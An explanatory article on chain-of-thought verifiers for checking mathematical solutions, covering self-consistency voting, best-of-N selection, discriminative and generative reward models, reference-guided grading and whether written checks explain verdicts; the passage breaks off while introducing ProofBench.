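# Chain-of-thought verifiers: checking step-by-step solutions without reference answers

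## What a verifier does and what counts as a reference

A chain-of-thought verifier is a language model that reads a proposed solution to a problem, writes out a check of it, and then judges whether the solution is correct. Researchers have developed such verifiers mainly for mathematics. Language models write fluent mathematical solutions that often contain mistakes, and outside textbooks and benchmarks there is usually no answer key to check them against.

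A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a problem $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole output $y$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens: $p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. Sampling means drawing each token at random according to these probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so it writes the same solution every time. At higher temperatures, repeated runs on the same problem give different solutions, some right and some wrong.

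A model's chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning it writes before its final answer. Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning*, describe how simply telling a model to think step by step can elicit it. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) report that a 6-billion-parameter model solved 5.2% of school word problems when trained to give only the final answer, compared with 20.6% when it wrote the steps first. The solver is the model that writes candidate solutions, and a verifier is a model that scores a candidate for correctness. One underlying model can do both.

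An example from *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) shows why the scoring is hard. Tim replaces a 60-dollar cable package with streaming. Netflix costs 10 dollars a month. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost 10 dollars a month each, but he gets 20% off for bundling them. How much does he save? The candidate solution prices the bundle at 80% of 10 dollars, or 8, adds 10 for Netflix, and subtracts the total of 18 from 60 to get 42. This overlooks the word "each". The two services together cost 20 dollars, or 16 after the discount, so Tim pays 26 and saves 34.

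Ten times 0.8 is 8, 10 plus 8 is 18, and 60 minus 18 is 42, so checking the candidate's arithmetic doesn't reveal the mistake. Weak solvers often fail this way. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, ran LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small and now old model, on GSM8K. Tim's problem comes from this set of 8,500 grade-school problems, which Cobbe's team released. Of the model's wrong solutions, 67.1% contained no false equation. To catch these, a verifier has to compare the solution with the problem.

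### Choosing among several candidates

Suppose the solver writes eight solutions to Tim's problem, and a verifier gives each a score between 0 and 1. The numbers are invented.

| Final answer | Solutions reaching it | Verifier's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 5 | 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 |
| 34 | 2 | 0.70, 0.90 |
| 50 (forgets the bundle) | 1 | 0.15 |

Self-consistency, the method Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, does not use the last column. It discards the reasoning, counts the final answers $a_i$, and returns the most common one, $\arg\max_a \sum_i \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$, which here is 42, by five votes to two. The method needs no verifier, extra training or labels, only final answers that a program can compare. It assumes that correct solutions agree on the final answer more than wrong solutions do,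 even when their reasoning differs. This is often true. On GSM8K, voting over 40 samples raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%; PaLM-540B was a large Google model of the time.

The hypothesis fails when the wrong solutions share a cause. Every solution that skips "each" and then calculates correctly gets 42, so if the solver is prone to that slip, further samples only add votes for 42. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how often voting lowers accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, by comparing the expected accuracy of a single sample with that of a vote over 64. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because large gains on a few questions outweighed losses on many. Both models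 are small and the questions are multiple choice, where wrong answers can easily coincide, so these rates are probably a poor guide to stronger solvers on open-ended problems.

In best-of-N, by contrast, the solver writes N candidates, the verifier scores each one, and the highest-scoring candidate becomes the answer. In the table, that is a solution ending in 34, with a score of 0.90. It makes no difference that five solutions end in 42, because the verifier scores each one separately. Best-of-N should help mainly where voting goes wrong, and results in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) support this. Its experiments drew 32 samples per problem. When correct samples were in the minority, the verifier picked a correct one 92.9% of the time on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, but only 38.3% of the time on GSM8K. When correct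 samples were in the majority, voting was already nearly perfect and the verifier added nothing.

As the 38.3% illustrates, a common wrong answer can still defeat best-of-N, though it need not, because best-of-N selects the solution with the highest score. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, an older, classifier-type verifier gave the solution ending in 42 a score of 0.999, while a generative verifier, which writes out its check first, gave it 0.0015. Under the classifier's scores, a solution ending in 34 would need more than 0.999 to be selected.

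A single wrong solution with an inflated score can also make best-of-N fail, unlike voting, and a larger N makes such a solution more likely to appear. Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy rose as they sampled up to 400 solutions per problem and fell beyond that, which they attributed to the growing risk of finding wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Letting the few top-ranked solutions vote on the final answer helped, and with 100 samples, three to five voters worked best.

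The upper limit on best-of-N is set by a verifier that never errs, usually called an oracle, which would find a correct solution whenever one was present among the N. If a solver is right with probability $p$ on each independent sample, best-of-N with an oracle succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. With eight samples, a solver that gets Tim's problem right a quarter of the time would succeed in about 90% of cases, even though voting would usually return 42. In experiments, the oracle is the answer key, so it also passes a solution that reaches the right number by accident.

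A verifier that selects among responses can improve on majority voting by at most the gap between voting and the oracle. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured this gap on 150 competition problems with three open reasoning models and 16 responses per problem. The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and a correct answer appeared among the responses 87.7% of the time, so a verifier could gain at most 9.3 percentage points. When the vote was wrong, a correct answer was present in only 43% of cases (95% interval 32% to 56%), and in the rest no verifier could have selected one.

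### Where the scores come from and how they go wrong

Cobbe and colleagues popularised this use of verifiers in 2021. Their verifier was discriminative, a language model with a small added component that outputs a score and no text. They first trained a solver briefly on GSM8K's training problems. The solver then wrote 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems, and the researchers labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. They trained the verifier on these labels. At test time, the solver wrote 100 solutions to each new problem and the verifier ranked them. A solver of 6 billion parameters with a verifier slightly outperformed one of 175 billion without one, a gain roughly equal to a thirtyfold increase in size.

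Even then, the verifier showed signs of not checking very deeply. A large solver paired with a small verifier did better than the reverse, and the team suspected that the verifier often relied on coarse cues to tell good solutions from bad. With little training data, the verifier gave no benefit.

Later discriminative verifiers generally learn from a loss of $-\log r$ on each correct solution and $-\log(1-r)$ on each incorrect one, where $r$ is the score. For a score of 0.999, the loss is 0.001 if the solution is correct and 6.9 if it is wrong, so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The trained verifier still scores solutions to new problems without first writing out any reasoning.

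A prompted judge is a general model that is instructed to grade solutions without being trained for the task. It can write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Zhang and colleagues told Gemini 1.0 Pro that it was a mathematics teacher and asked it to go through the solution step by step, then answer yes or no. It did worse than verifiers they had trained from much smaller Gemma models. That comparison dates from 2024, and a current model might be a far better judge.

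The errors of a verifier that accepts or rejects solutions are described by its precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, and its recall, the share of correct solutions that it accepts. If the verifier gives scores, both depend on the threshold for acceptance. In the invented table, a threshold of 0.25 accepts both correct solutions, which end in 34, and one incorrect solution ending in 42, so precision is two thirds and recall is 100%. Raising the threshold to 0.80 increases precision to 100% but rejects one of the correct solutions, which reduces recall to a half.

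Hegde reports an example of this trade-off. The method turns a written solution into a small program, changes one number in the question, and compares the program's output with the solver's answer to the changed question. Of the solutions that passed, 60.6% were correct, compared with 31.6% of all solutions tested. But the check rejected 45.5% of the correct solutions, so its recall was at most 54.5%. That may be acceptable to someone who will act on an accepted answer and so cares about precision, but not to someone who has few correct solutions to begin with and would lose about half of them. Best-of-N selection doesn't depend directly on precision or recall. It only requires a correct solution to get the highest score, which can happen even if the verifier scores every solution below 0.1.

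Verdicts also differ in scope. An outcome verdict covers the whole solution, and for Tim's candidate it is "incorrect". A step-level verifier, such as the one Lightman and colleagues trained in 2023, judges each step and should flag the line that prices the bundle at 8 dollars. Ke and colleagues use the field's usual names for the two, outcome reward models and process reward models. The difference matters most when the final answer is right. When labels are based on final answers, a solution is marked correct even if faulty reasoning happened to reach the right number, and a verifier trained on those labels learns from the false positives.

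### What "without reference answers" can mean

For Tim's problem, the reference answer is 34. A reference solution is the full working: 20 dollars for the two services, 16 after the discount, 26 with Netflix, 34 saved. A program that has only the answer can mark the candidate wrong but cannot locate the mistake, whereas a grader with the full working can compare the two solutions step by step and stop where the candidate has 8 instead of 16.

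GSM8K supplies both reference answers and reference solutions, because the people who wrote its problems also wrote out solutions. Models can write reference solutions too. When Zhang and colleagues prepared their training data, they accepted any model-written solution that reached the correct final answer and gave it to a grading model as a reference, a practice called reference-guided grading. Anyone with a set of correct answers and a reasonably good solver can therefore produce reference solutions, though some will reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

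The phrase "without reference answers" can therefore make three separate claims. It can mean that the verifier consults no reference when it grades a solution, that no reference went into its training, or that no reference exists because nobody has solved the problem. Papers do not always make clear which they intend. Hegde does: "reference-free" there describes the moment of use only, and one of the two checks in that work learned from labelled solutions. (Hegde's definition also rules out any separately trained judge model, a restriction that most work on verifiers does not share.)

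Discriminative verifiers in the style of Cobbe's grade a new solution using only the problem, without a reference answer, but they are trained on hundreds of thousands of labels that came from an answer key. The generative verifiers that Zhang's team trained on GSM8K also grade without references, but they rely on references more heavily in training, since both answers and worked solutions went into their training data.

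A prompted judge is reference-free in use as long as its prompt contains no reference. It is also reference-free in training, but only in the narrow sense that nobody trained it to grade. The underlying model may well have learned mathematics through rewards for matching known final answers, which *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes as the conventional approach. Self-consistency needs no labels of its own either, but the solver it relies on may well have been trained the same way.

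Shao's team took a different approach because they focused on proof problems, many of which have no final answer to compare. Mathematicians scored sample proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 against a general list of requirements, and the verifier learned to predict those scores without seeing a reference solution. This comes closer to the claim about training than the GSM8K verifiers do, but it still relied on people, at least at the start, because expert grades replaced the answer key.

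*UQ* (2025) is the clearest case in which no reference answer exists. Nie, Liu and colleagues collected 500 questions from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites that had gone unanswered for at least two years, and built checks from prompted models to screen new attempts. They concede that some of the questions may have been solved elsewhere. They call the checks "validators" because the goal is to rule out wrong answers before a human expert looks, and they do not expect a pass to prove an answer right. The best solver they tested passed the screening on 15% of the questions.

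The claims are fairly independent. For example, a verifier trained on thousands of answer keys can grade an attempt at an open problem, which has no key, but nobody can compute its precision or recall on that problem. Nie and colleagues faced this difficulty with their validators. To estimate how often the verdicts were right, they used 500 questions with known answers from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark, as a stand-in for open problems.

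## Verifiers that write out their reasoning

A discriminative verifier starts as a language model, but its training does not use the model's ability to write. In August 2024 Zhang and colleagues proposed verifiers that keep this ability and give their verdict as text. They called the method GenRM, short for generative reward model (a reward model is any model that scores outputs), and presented it at the ICLR 2025 conference. They trained one form that answers yes or no directly and another that writes a rationale first. Comparing the two gives some idea of how much writing the rationale helps.

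### A verdict in one word

The direct form reads the problem, the candidate solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" Its score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as the next token:

$$r_{\text{Direct}}(x,y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y$ is the candidate solution, $I$ is the question, and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The probability is more useful than the word alone because best-of-N has to rank candidates, including several that would get a "Yes".

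During training, the model sees equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, each followed by the right word, "Yes" or "No". The loss is $-\log p_\theta(\text{Yes})$ on a correct solution and $-\log p_\theta(\text{No})$ on an incorrect one. Once the model has learned that only these two words can follow the question, the probability of "No" is practically one minus the probability of "Yes", and the loss is then the same as a discriminative verifier's. As expected, replacing the numerical score with a word gained little, and the direct form matched or slightly outperformed the discriminative verifier on every task.

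### Writing the check first

In the second form, the prompt after the solution is "Let's verify step by step." The model writes a rationale $v$, the yes-or-no question follows, and the score is the probability of "Yes" at that point:

$$r_{\text{CoT}}(x,y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}}, v, I), \qquad v \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}})$$

$I_{\text{CoT}}$ is the new prompt, and $\sim$ means that $v$ is a sample. A second run may produce a different rationale and therefore a different score, so Zhang's team averaged the score over 32 rationales per solution by default.

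Both forms learn by next-token prediction, the same procedure that trains language models in general. For a dataset $D$ of inputs $u$ and target texts $w$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta, D) = -\mathbb{E}_{(u,w)\sim D}\Big[\sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid u, w_{<t})\Big]$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position $t$, $w_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired output.) The full loss combines two datasets:

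$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GenRM}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta, D_{\text{verify}}) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta, D_{\text{correct}})$$

In $D_{\text{verify}}$, the input is a problem with a candidate solution and the target is the verdict. In the second form, the target also includes a rationale before the verdict. In $D_{\text{correct}}$, the input is a problem alone and the target is a correct solution. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the solution-writing examples count. Zhang's team used 1/3 for word-list tasks and 1/4 for GSM8K.

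In the second form, the loss is summed over tokens, so a 150-token rationale contributes 150 terms and the verdict contributes one. Training therefore mostly teaches the verifier to imitate the text of good checks, which comes before the verdict.

### What the writing adds

For Tim's streaming problem, the discriminative verifier gave the wrong solution a score of 0.999, and the rationale-writing verifier gave it 0.0015. The printed five-line check accepts the 60 dollars for cable and the 10 for Netflix. In the third line it copies the candidate's bundle price of 8 dollars, marks it incorrect, and calculates (10 + 10) × 0.8 = 16 dollars instead. It then uses the 16 to get a total of 26 and a saving of 34, marks the candidate's last two lines incorrect, and answers "No". The 0.0015 is an average over 32 rationales, so none of them can have given "Yes" a probability above about 0.05.

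A model that outputs a score directly has to notice "each", derive 16 and compare it with the candidate's 8 in a single pass through its network, without writing anything down. A model that writes out its reasoning makes one pass for every token, so once it has written "$20", it can use that figure to calculate the discount. Zhang and colleagues present this as a hypothesis on their conference slides: "LLMs need tokens to think, even for verification."

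Other examples in the paper show the same kind of slip. In one, a baker needs a quarter of a pound of butter for a dozen croissants and makes four dozen a day for a week. The candidate solution divides 336 croissants by 12 and gives 28 pounds, but 28 is the number of dozens. The discriminative verifier scored this solution 0.9999, while the written check supplied the missing multiplication by a quarter and got 7. The discriminative verifier also erred in the other direction, giving 0.04 to a correct solution ending in 16 weeks. The generative verifier that Zhang and colleagues trained gave that solution 0.51, which is better but only just above one half. The team chose which examples to publish, so these show how a written check can help but not how often it does.

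### Word lists and school problems

The cleanest trial used two tasks, joining the last letters of a list of words and sorting a list of words alphabetically, because a program can check every step of both. Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, wrote the candidate solutions, and another copy became the verifier.

The program also wrote the training rationales, which contain no errors. Asked to sort "cell, apple, courage", Gemma-2B compared only the first letters and answered "apple, courage, cell". In its rationale, the program checks whether the answer contains the same words as the input (yes), whether "apple" and "courage" are in order (yes), and whether "courage" and "cell" are in order (no), and concludes that the answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues generated about 50,000 training examples for the letter task and 100,000 for sorting, all with lists of two to four words. They tested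 on lists of six words for the letter task and five for sorting.

Averaged over the two tasks, the share of problems solved rose from 5% to 45.3% with 32 candidates per problem. The 5% appears to be the solver's success rate on a single attempt with no verifier, so the gain includes what any competent verifier would have added by choosing among 32 candidates. The gain over other verifiers was smaller. The team estimates that the generative verifier matched the discriminative one with 1.5 times fewer candidates, or about 21 instead of 32. It also nearly matched the oracle, so most of the remaining 55% of problems must have had no correct candidate.

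No program can write the rationales for GSM8K, so Zhang's team gave Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model from late 2023, a worked solution to each problem and had it write them. The same model generated 50 solutions to each of about 7,200 training problems, and the team kept at most 16 correct and 16 incorrect solutions per problem. The verifier was a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. When it chose among 16 candidate solutions per problem, accuracy on about 1,300 test problems rose from 73% to 93.4%.

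The rationale-writing verifier beat four baselines on both kinds of task: self-consistency voting, a discriminative verifier, a prompted judge and a DPO verifier. DPO, or direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of solutions to make the correct one more probable than the incorrect one, and a solution's probability then serves as its score. On GSM8K, the lead over the discriminative verifier was small. Zhang and colleagues report that the rationale-writing verifier needed 1.2 times fewer candidates to match its performance, roughly 13 instead of 16. It also required far more computation, because 16 candidates with 32 rationales each come to 512 written checks per problem, compared with 16 scores from the discriminative verifier.

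These results are for 2024 models on GSM8K, an easy benchmark that no longer separates strong models. An accuracy of 93.4% leaves fewer than 90 test problems unsolved. When the team combined the verifier's scores with voting, accuracy reached only 93.5%, which they think was probably because there was little left to gain. The larger gains on harder problems, which the team did not train on, are better evidence for the method.

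On every task, the two kinds of verifier also differed in their training data, not just in whether they wrote out their reasoning when used. For each solution, the discriminative verifier received only a label, correct or incorrect, while the generative verifier received text identifying where the solution went wrong and often giving the right value. Some of the generative verifier's advantage may come from this more detailed training data, and that part would remain if it answered without writing out its reasoning. The direct form can't test this because it was also trained only on verdicts. A cleaner control would train a verifier on rationales and then have it answer "Yes" or "No" immediately.

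### Learning to solve and to check together

To measure the effect of the solution-writing term in the loss, Zhang's team also trained verifiers with its weight, $\lambda$, set to zero. Adding correct solutions to the training data improved best-of-N accuracy for both forms of verifier on GSM8K and both word-list tasks, but giving them too much weight reduced it. With a 7-billion-parameter direct verifier on GSM8K, the team tried weights of 0, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1, and found 1/4 a good value. All five gave accuracies of roughly 88% to 90%, so the choice made only a small difference on this benchmark.

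Adding verification to a model's training on correct solutions also made it better at solving problems. The team measured this by sampling several solutions from each model and having an oracle choose among them, so the verifier's quality did not affect the result. The gain was larger on word lists than on GSM8K, perhaps because the GSM8K rationales contained mistakes.

Zhang's team suggest that learning to verify deepens a model's understanding of how to solve problems. A simpler explanation that would also fit is that learning to write checks gives the model extra practice at solving, because the checks contain many of the same steps. A word-list rationale states that "b" is the last letter of "Jacob", which a solver of that task has to know, and the check on Tim's problem contains a complete correct solution. This overlap may also be why correct solutions help the verifier, which has to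 produce its own figures before it can compare them with the candidate's.

### Two related methods

Within a few months, two other groups also published work in which a model writes before judging: *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) and *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024). The second paper also uses the same short name, GenRM. Both papers work mainly with preferences, meaning judgements that one response to a request is better than another, so their models differ in several ways from a verifier of mathematical solutions.

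| | Zhang and colleagues | Ankner and colleagues | Mahan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | one solution | one response | two responses side by side |
| Form of the verdict | probability of "Yes" | number from a separate component | token naming the better response |
| Training labels | correct or incorrect | which of two responses is better | which of two responses is better |
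| Who wrote the training rationales | a program, or Gemini 1.0 Pro with a worked solution in view | Llama-3.1-405B at first, then the model itself | mainly the model itself |

In Critique-out-Loud, the model writes a critique $c$ of a response, and a small added component reads the whole text and outputs a score $r$. For a pair with a better response $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+,c^+) - r(x,y^-,c^-)\big)$$

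plus a weighted term for writing the critiques, where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Only the difference between the two scores matters. Adding five to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so a score by itself can't be read as the probability that a response is correct. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models (2025)*, a survey, treats models that write a critique and then output a number as a special type of generative reward model.

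A much larger model, Llama-3.1-405B, first wrote critiques that the smaller model learned to imitate. The smaller model then wrote its own critiques of all the training responses, and the scoring component learned from those. On RewardBench, a test of 2,985 pairs, Ankner and colleagues found that the critiques raised accuracy by 4.65 percentage points for a model of 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 for one of 70 billion. The benefit was smaller when the models had to pick the best of 16 responses to open-ended requests, where the share of comparisons won against a fixed opponent rose by 1.84 and 0.89 points, respectively. Training the scoring component on Llama-3.1-405B's critiques instead of the model's own lowered that share by 3.31 and 1.56 points, more than the whole gain, apparently because a scorer has to learn from the kind of text it will read later.

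Zhang's team expected this design to check reasoning problems poorly because nobody filtered the critiques for correctness. They also objected that the separate scoring component prevents a single model from learning to solve and verify together. This objection seems overstated, because Ankner's loss already includes a term for writing text, and that term could presumably cover solutions too.

The models in *Generative Reward Models* choose between two responses, with or without writing out their reasoning first. Mahan and colleagues used no reference solutions and started from Llama-3.1-8B. They had it write rationales for pairs with a known preference, kept the rationales that ended in the right choice, and trained the model on them. This did not improve accuracy on held-out pairs, which was 67.75% before training and 67.4% after. A random guess is right half the time, so filtering only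 on the final choice lets many bad rationales through. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer rationales that led to right choices over those that led to wrong ones. This raised accuracy to 73.9%, about the same as trained models that wrote no rationales.

Writing out a rationale helped when the test material differed from the training material. After training on a dataset of mathematics, code and logic, the model that wrote rationales scored 90.2% on held-out pairs from that dataset, while models that gave only a verdict scored around 94%. On the reasoning problems in RewardBench, the rationale-writing model scored 87.2% and the best verdict-only model scored 70.8%, lower than the 76.6% the untrained model scored when prompted to reason. These results independently support the idea that written reasoning helps, and they suggest that it helps mostly with unfamiliar problems.

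One of Mahan's experiments gives some reason for caution about training on rationales whose writer already knew the right choice. The resulting model did as well as the DPO version on familiar pairs but fell below the untrained model on RewardBench. Mahan's team suspect that such rationales differ too much from what the model would write unaided. The grader that wrote Zhang's training rationales for GSM8K also knew the answer, because it was given a worked solution.

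### Whether the written check produces the verdict

A verifier's rationale may not be the reason for its verdict. In the formula for $r_{\text{CoT}}$, the probability of "Yes" depends on the rationale $v$, but also on the problem $x$ and the solution $y$, so the model could judge from $x$ and $y$ alone.

An example in the appendix of Zhang and colleagues' paper casts doubt on this reading. Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half that time recording it and 90 minutes editing it. The problem asks what percentage of her time she spent editing. The candidate solution finds 2 hours for recording, adds 4, 2 and 1.5 to get 7.5 hours, then divides 90 by 7.5 and answers 12%. The first two steps are correct, but the third mixes minutes with hours. The right answer is 1.5 divided by 7.5, or 20%.

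The verifier's check accepts the first step and marks the second incorrect. Its complaint is that the solution should have converted 90 minutes to 1.5 hours before adding, which is what the solution did, and the check's own total is the same 7.5. It then correctly faults the third step and answers "No". The verdict is right, and one of the two faults it cites is imaginary. (Where the example appears in the body of the paper, the second step is cut, so a reader sees only the valid criticism.)

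Suppose the candidate had gone on to calculate 20%. If wrongly marking one step as faulty is enough to produce a "No", the verifier would have rejected a correct solution. Otherwise, the marks don't determine the verdict, and the list of faults doesn't reliably show why the solution failed.

Two more of the printed checks show the same pattern. In a problem about ages, the candidate sets up a wrong equation, solves it and concludes that Jim is 44. The check marks the equation and the lines that follow from it correct, and marks only the conclusion wrong, after working out separately that Jim is 24. In a problem about ice cream, the check calculates a total of 6 scoops but then gives the answer as 4. It rejects the candidate's answer of 3, which matches neither number.

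In all three cases the verifier reached a different answer from the candidate's, and its verdicts fit that disagreement better than they fit its marks on individual steps. Perhaps the verifier mostly solves the problem again, compares the answers, and then marks steps as wrong without much precision. Three examples are too few to establish this, but an experiment could test it by keeping Carol's problem and the candidate solution fixed, editing the rationale so that it reaches 12% and approves every step, and checking whether the probability of "Yes" rises. Zhang's team did not report such a test.

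Their results do support the weaker claim that a rationale's content matters on average. Verifiers that wrote rationales chose better solutions than verifiers that didn't, and better training rationales produced better verifiers. That is enough for ranking candidates, but not for using the check itself, for example to tell a student which step to fix. Following the check, Carol's solver would have gone back to a step that needed no correction.

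Later work has begun to grade the rationale separately. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models (2026)* lists training for consistent rationales among recent developments in the field. *EnGRICH (2026)*, which trains models to compare pairs of responses, measures how well a written critique covers the points that human reviewers raised. GPT-5.5 turns the reviewers' feedback into a checklist, splits the model's critique into separate claims, and matches claims to items one to one. If $M$ is the total strength of the matches, $a$ the number of claims and $h$ the number of items, the critique scores $2M/(a+h)$. A critique that makes five claims and fully matches three of four items scores 6/9, or 0.67, even if its verdict is right. Invented faults lower the score because they increase $a$. But the measure needs human feedback on each pair, and it relies on another language model for the matching,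 so that model's reading errors also affect the score.

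## Learning to grade with a reference solution, then grading without one

A generative verifier learns to write checks by imitating those in its training data, so its quality depends heavily on who wrote them and what information the writer had. For GSM8K, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the checks, but it graded poorly when given only a problem and a candidate solution. Zhang's team therefore gave it a worked solution as well, then trained the verifier to produce the same gradings without seeing that solution.

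### A judge that solves the problem first

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tried this kind of help on GPT-4. They tested whether a strong model could replace people in rating chat assistants, and on open-ended requests it mostly could. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%. Mathematics was an exception. GPT-4 could solve one elementary problem on its own but misjudged two assistants' answers to it, apparently because those answers misled it.

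They first told GPT-4 to work out its own answer before grading the assistants. This often failed because the assistants' answers were already in the prompt, and GPT-4 repeated their mistakes in its own working. So they had GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate run, without seeing the assistants' answers, and then put its solution into the grading prompt as a reference.

The test used ten mathematics questions, with answers from two small models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 20 judgements. A judgement counted as a failure if it called an incorrect answer correct. GPT-4 failed 14 times with the ordinary prompt, 6 times when it solved the problem inside the grading prompt, and 3 times with the reference. The drop from 14 to 3 is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 6 and 3 could be.

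GPT-4 wrote the reference in this experiment, so the reference could be wrong and contained nothing GPT-4 couldn't work out. The benefit must have come from solving the problem before seeing anyone else's answer. A reference in the GSM8K recipe adds information because its final number matches an answer key. When a problem has no known answer, a verifier can still solve it separately and compare, as GPT-4 did, but nobody can confirm that the verifier's own solution is correct.

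### The training recipe

The recipe starts from the labelled solutions that Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote for the training problems. The same model then writes gradings of each one. The prompt tells it to act as a mathematics teacher and contains the problem, the solution to grade and, under the heading "Expected Answer", another solution with full working that reached the right number. The model has to verify the solution step by step, use the Expected Answer to find any erroneous step, and finish with "Yes" or "No". Zhang and colleagues gave the same model this prompt, without the reference and the instruction to use it, as a baseline judge.

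Gemini wrote the candidates, the references and the gradings, so the method needs no stronger model and no human grader. The only outside knowledge is the answer key, used to determine which of Gemini's solutions can serve as references.

The team then kept a rationale only if its verdict matched the answer checker's label. They also dropped a solution unless more than 50% of its rationales agreed with that label.

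The 50% rule guards against wrong labels. The checker compares strings or uses an algebra program, and it sometimes marks a correct answer wrong because of how the solver wrote it. It also passes solutions that reach the right number through bad reasoning. Suppose the grader writes ten rationales for one of these flawed solutions. Eight find the flaw and end in "No", and two miss it and end in "Yes". Filtering on verdicts alone would keep only the two bad rationales. The 50% rule discards the solution because only 20% of its rationales agree with the checker.

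The rule tends to remove solutions whose faults are hardest to find, which are also the ones a verifier most needs to practise on. If the grader usually misses a subtle fault even with the reference solution, most of its rationales will end in "Yes" and disagree with a correct label, so the solution is dropped from the training set.

*Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (2024) addresses the problem of lucky solutions by filtering the verifier's training data. It reports that verifiers are more reliable when they learn from well-reasoned solutions, and it has a model compare pairs of solutions to select better ones. This filter needs no extra human labels either, though too many rounds of comparison may favour longer text.

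Finally, the team removed the reference and trained the verifier to produce the rationale and verdict from only the problem and the candidate solution. Zhang and colleagues note on their slides that training therefore matches use, since the verifier has no reference in either.

### Why a right verdict is not enough

Zhang and colleagues considered a simpler method: have the grader work from the problem and the solution alone, without a reference, and keep the rationales that reach the right verdict. They found that these rationales were often poor, because a random yes or no is right half the time.

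The more often a grader guesses, the more unsound rationales get through the filter. Suppose a grader reads 1,000 wrong solutions, finds the real fault in 400, and guesses on the other 600, rejecting 300 of those by luck. The filter keeps 700 rationales, and 300 of them (43%) give a bad reason for a right verdict. If the grader instead finds the fault in 900 and guesses on 100 with the same luck, the filter keeps 950 rationales, and only 50 (about 5%) are unsound.

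These figures assume that a grader with a reference still guesses when it can't find the fault, but it can more easily compare the two final answers. For Tim's streaming problem, the candidate ends in 42 and the reference in 34, so the grader can answer "No" without checking any steps. It can then blame any line and still pass the filter.

Let $f$ be the chance that the grader finds the real fault in a wrong solution, and $g$ the chance that it gives the right verdict when it has not. The unsound share of the kept rationales is

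$$\frac{(1-f)\,g}{f+(1-f)\,g}$$

Pure guessing gives $g = 1/2$. When there is a final answer to compare, $g$ is close to 1, so the filter removes almost nothing and the unsound share is $1-f$.

| Invented case | Finds the fault ($f$) | Right verdict otherwise ($g$) | Kept out of 1,000 | Unsound share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 40% | 50% | 700 | 43% |
| Reference, grader guesses when stuck | 90% | 50% | 950 | 5% |
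| Reference, grader compares answers when stuck | 90% | 100% | 1,000 | 10% |
| Reference that doesn't help find faults | 40% | 100% | 1,000 | 60% |

The result in the last row is worse than having no reference. A reference weakens the filter, so the grader has to find enough additional faults to make up for that. A grader that finds 40% of faults without a reference would have to find more than 57% with one before the kept rationales became sounder.

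The recipe therefore depends on the reference helping the grader find errors as well as reach the right verdict. It also depends on the verifier being able to find errors without the reference.

### How much a reference helps the grader

Unsurprisingly, a reference helps a lot when the judge only has to give a verdict. *LiveBench* (2024), which introduced a benchmark of regularly renewed questions, includes a small test of GPT-4 Turbo as a judge of competition mathematics and logic puzzles. Without the right answers, the judge's error rate was far too high on every task. The paper treats it as obvious that a judge with the right answer would grade correctly, and acknowledges that a more detailed prompt might have lowered the error rate.

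Proofs are a better test of fault-finding because they usually have no final answer to compare. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProofBench, a set of 145 competition problems with 435 proofs written by three models. Five people with strong competition backgrounds scored the proofs from 0 to 7. Six models then graded the same proofs under four conditions: with only general grading instructions, with a reference solution, with a marking scheme, and with both.

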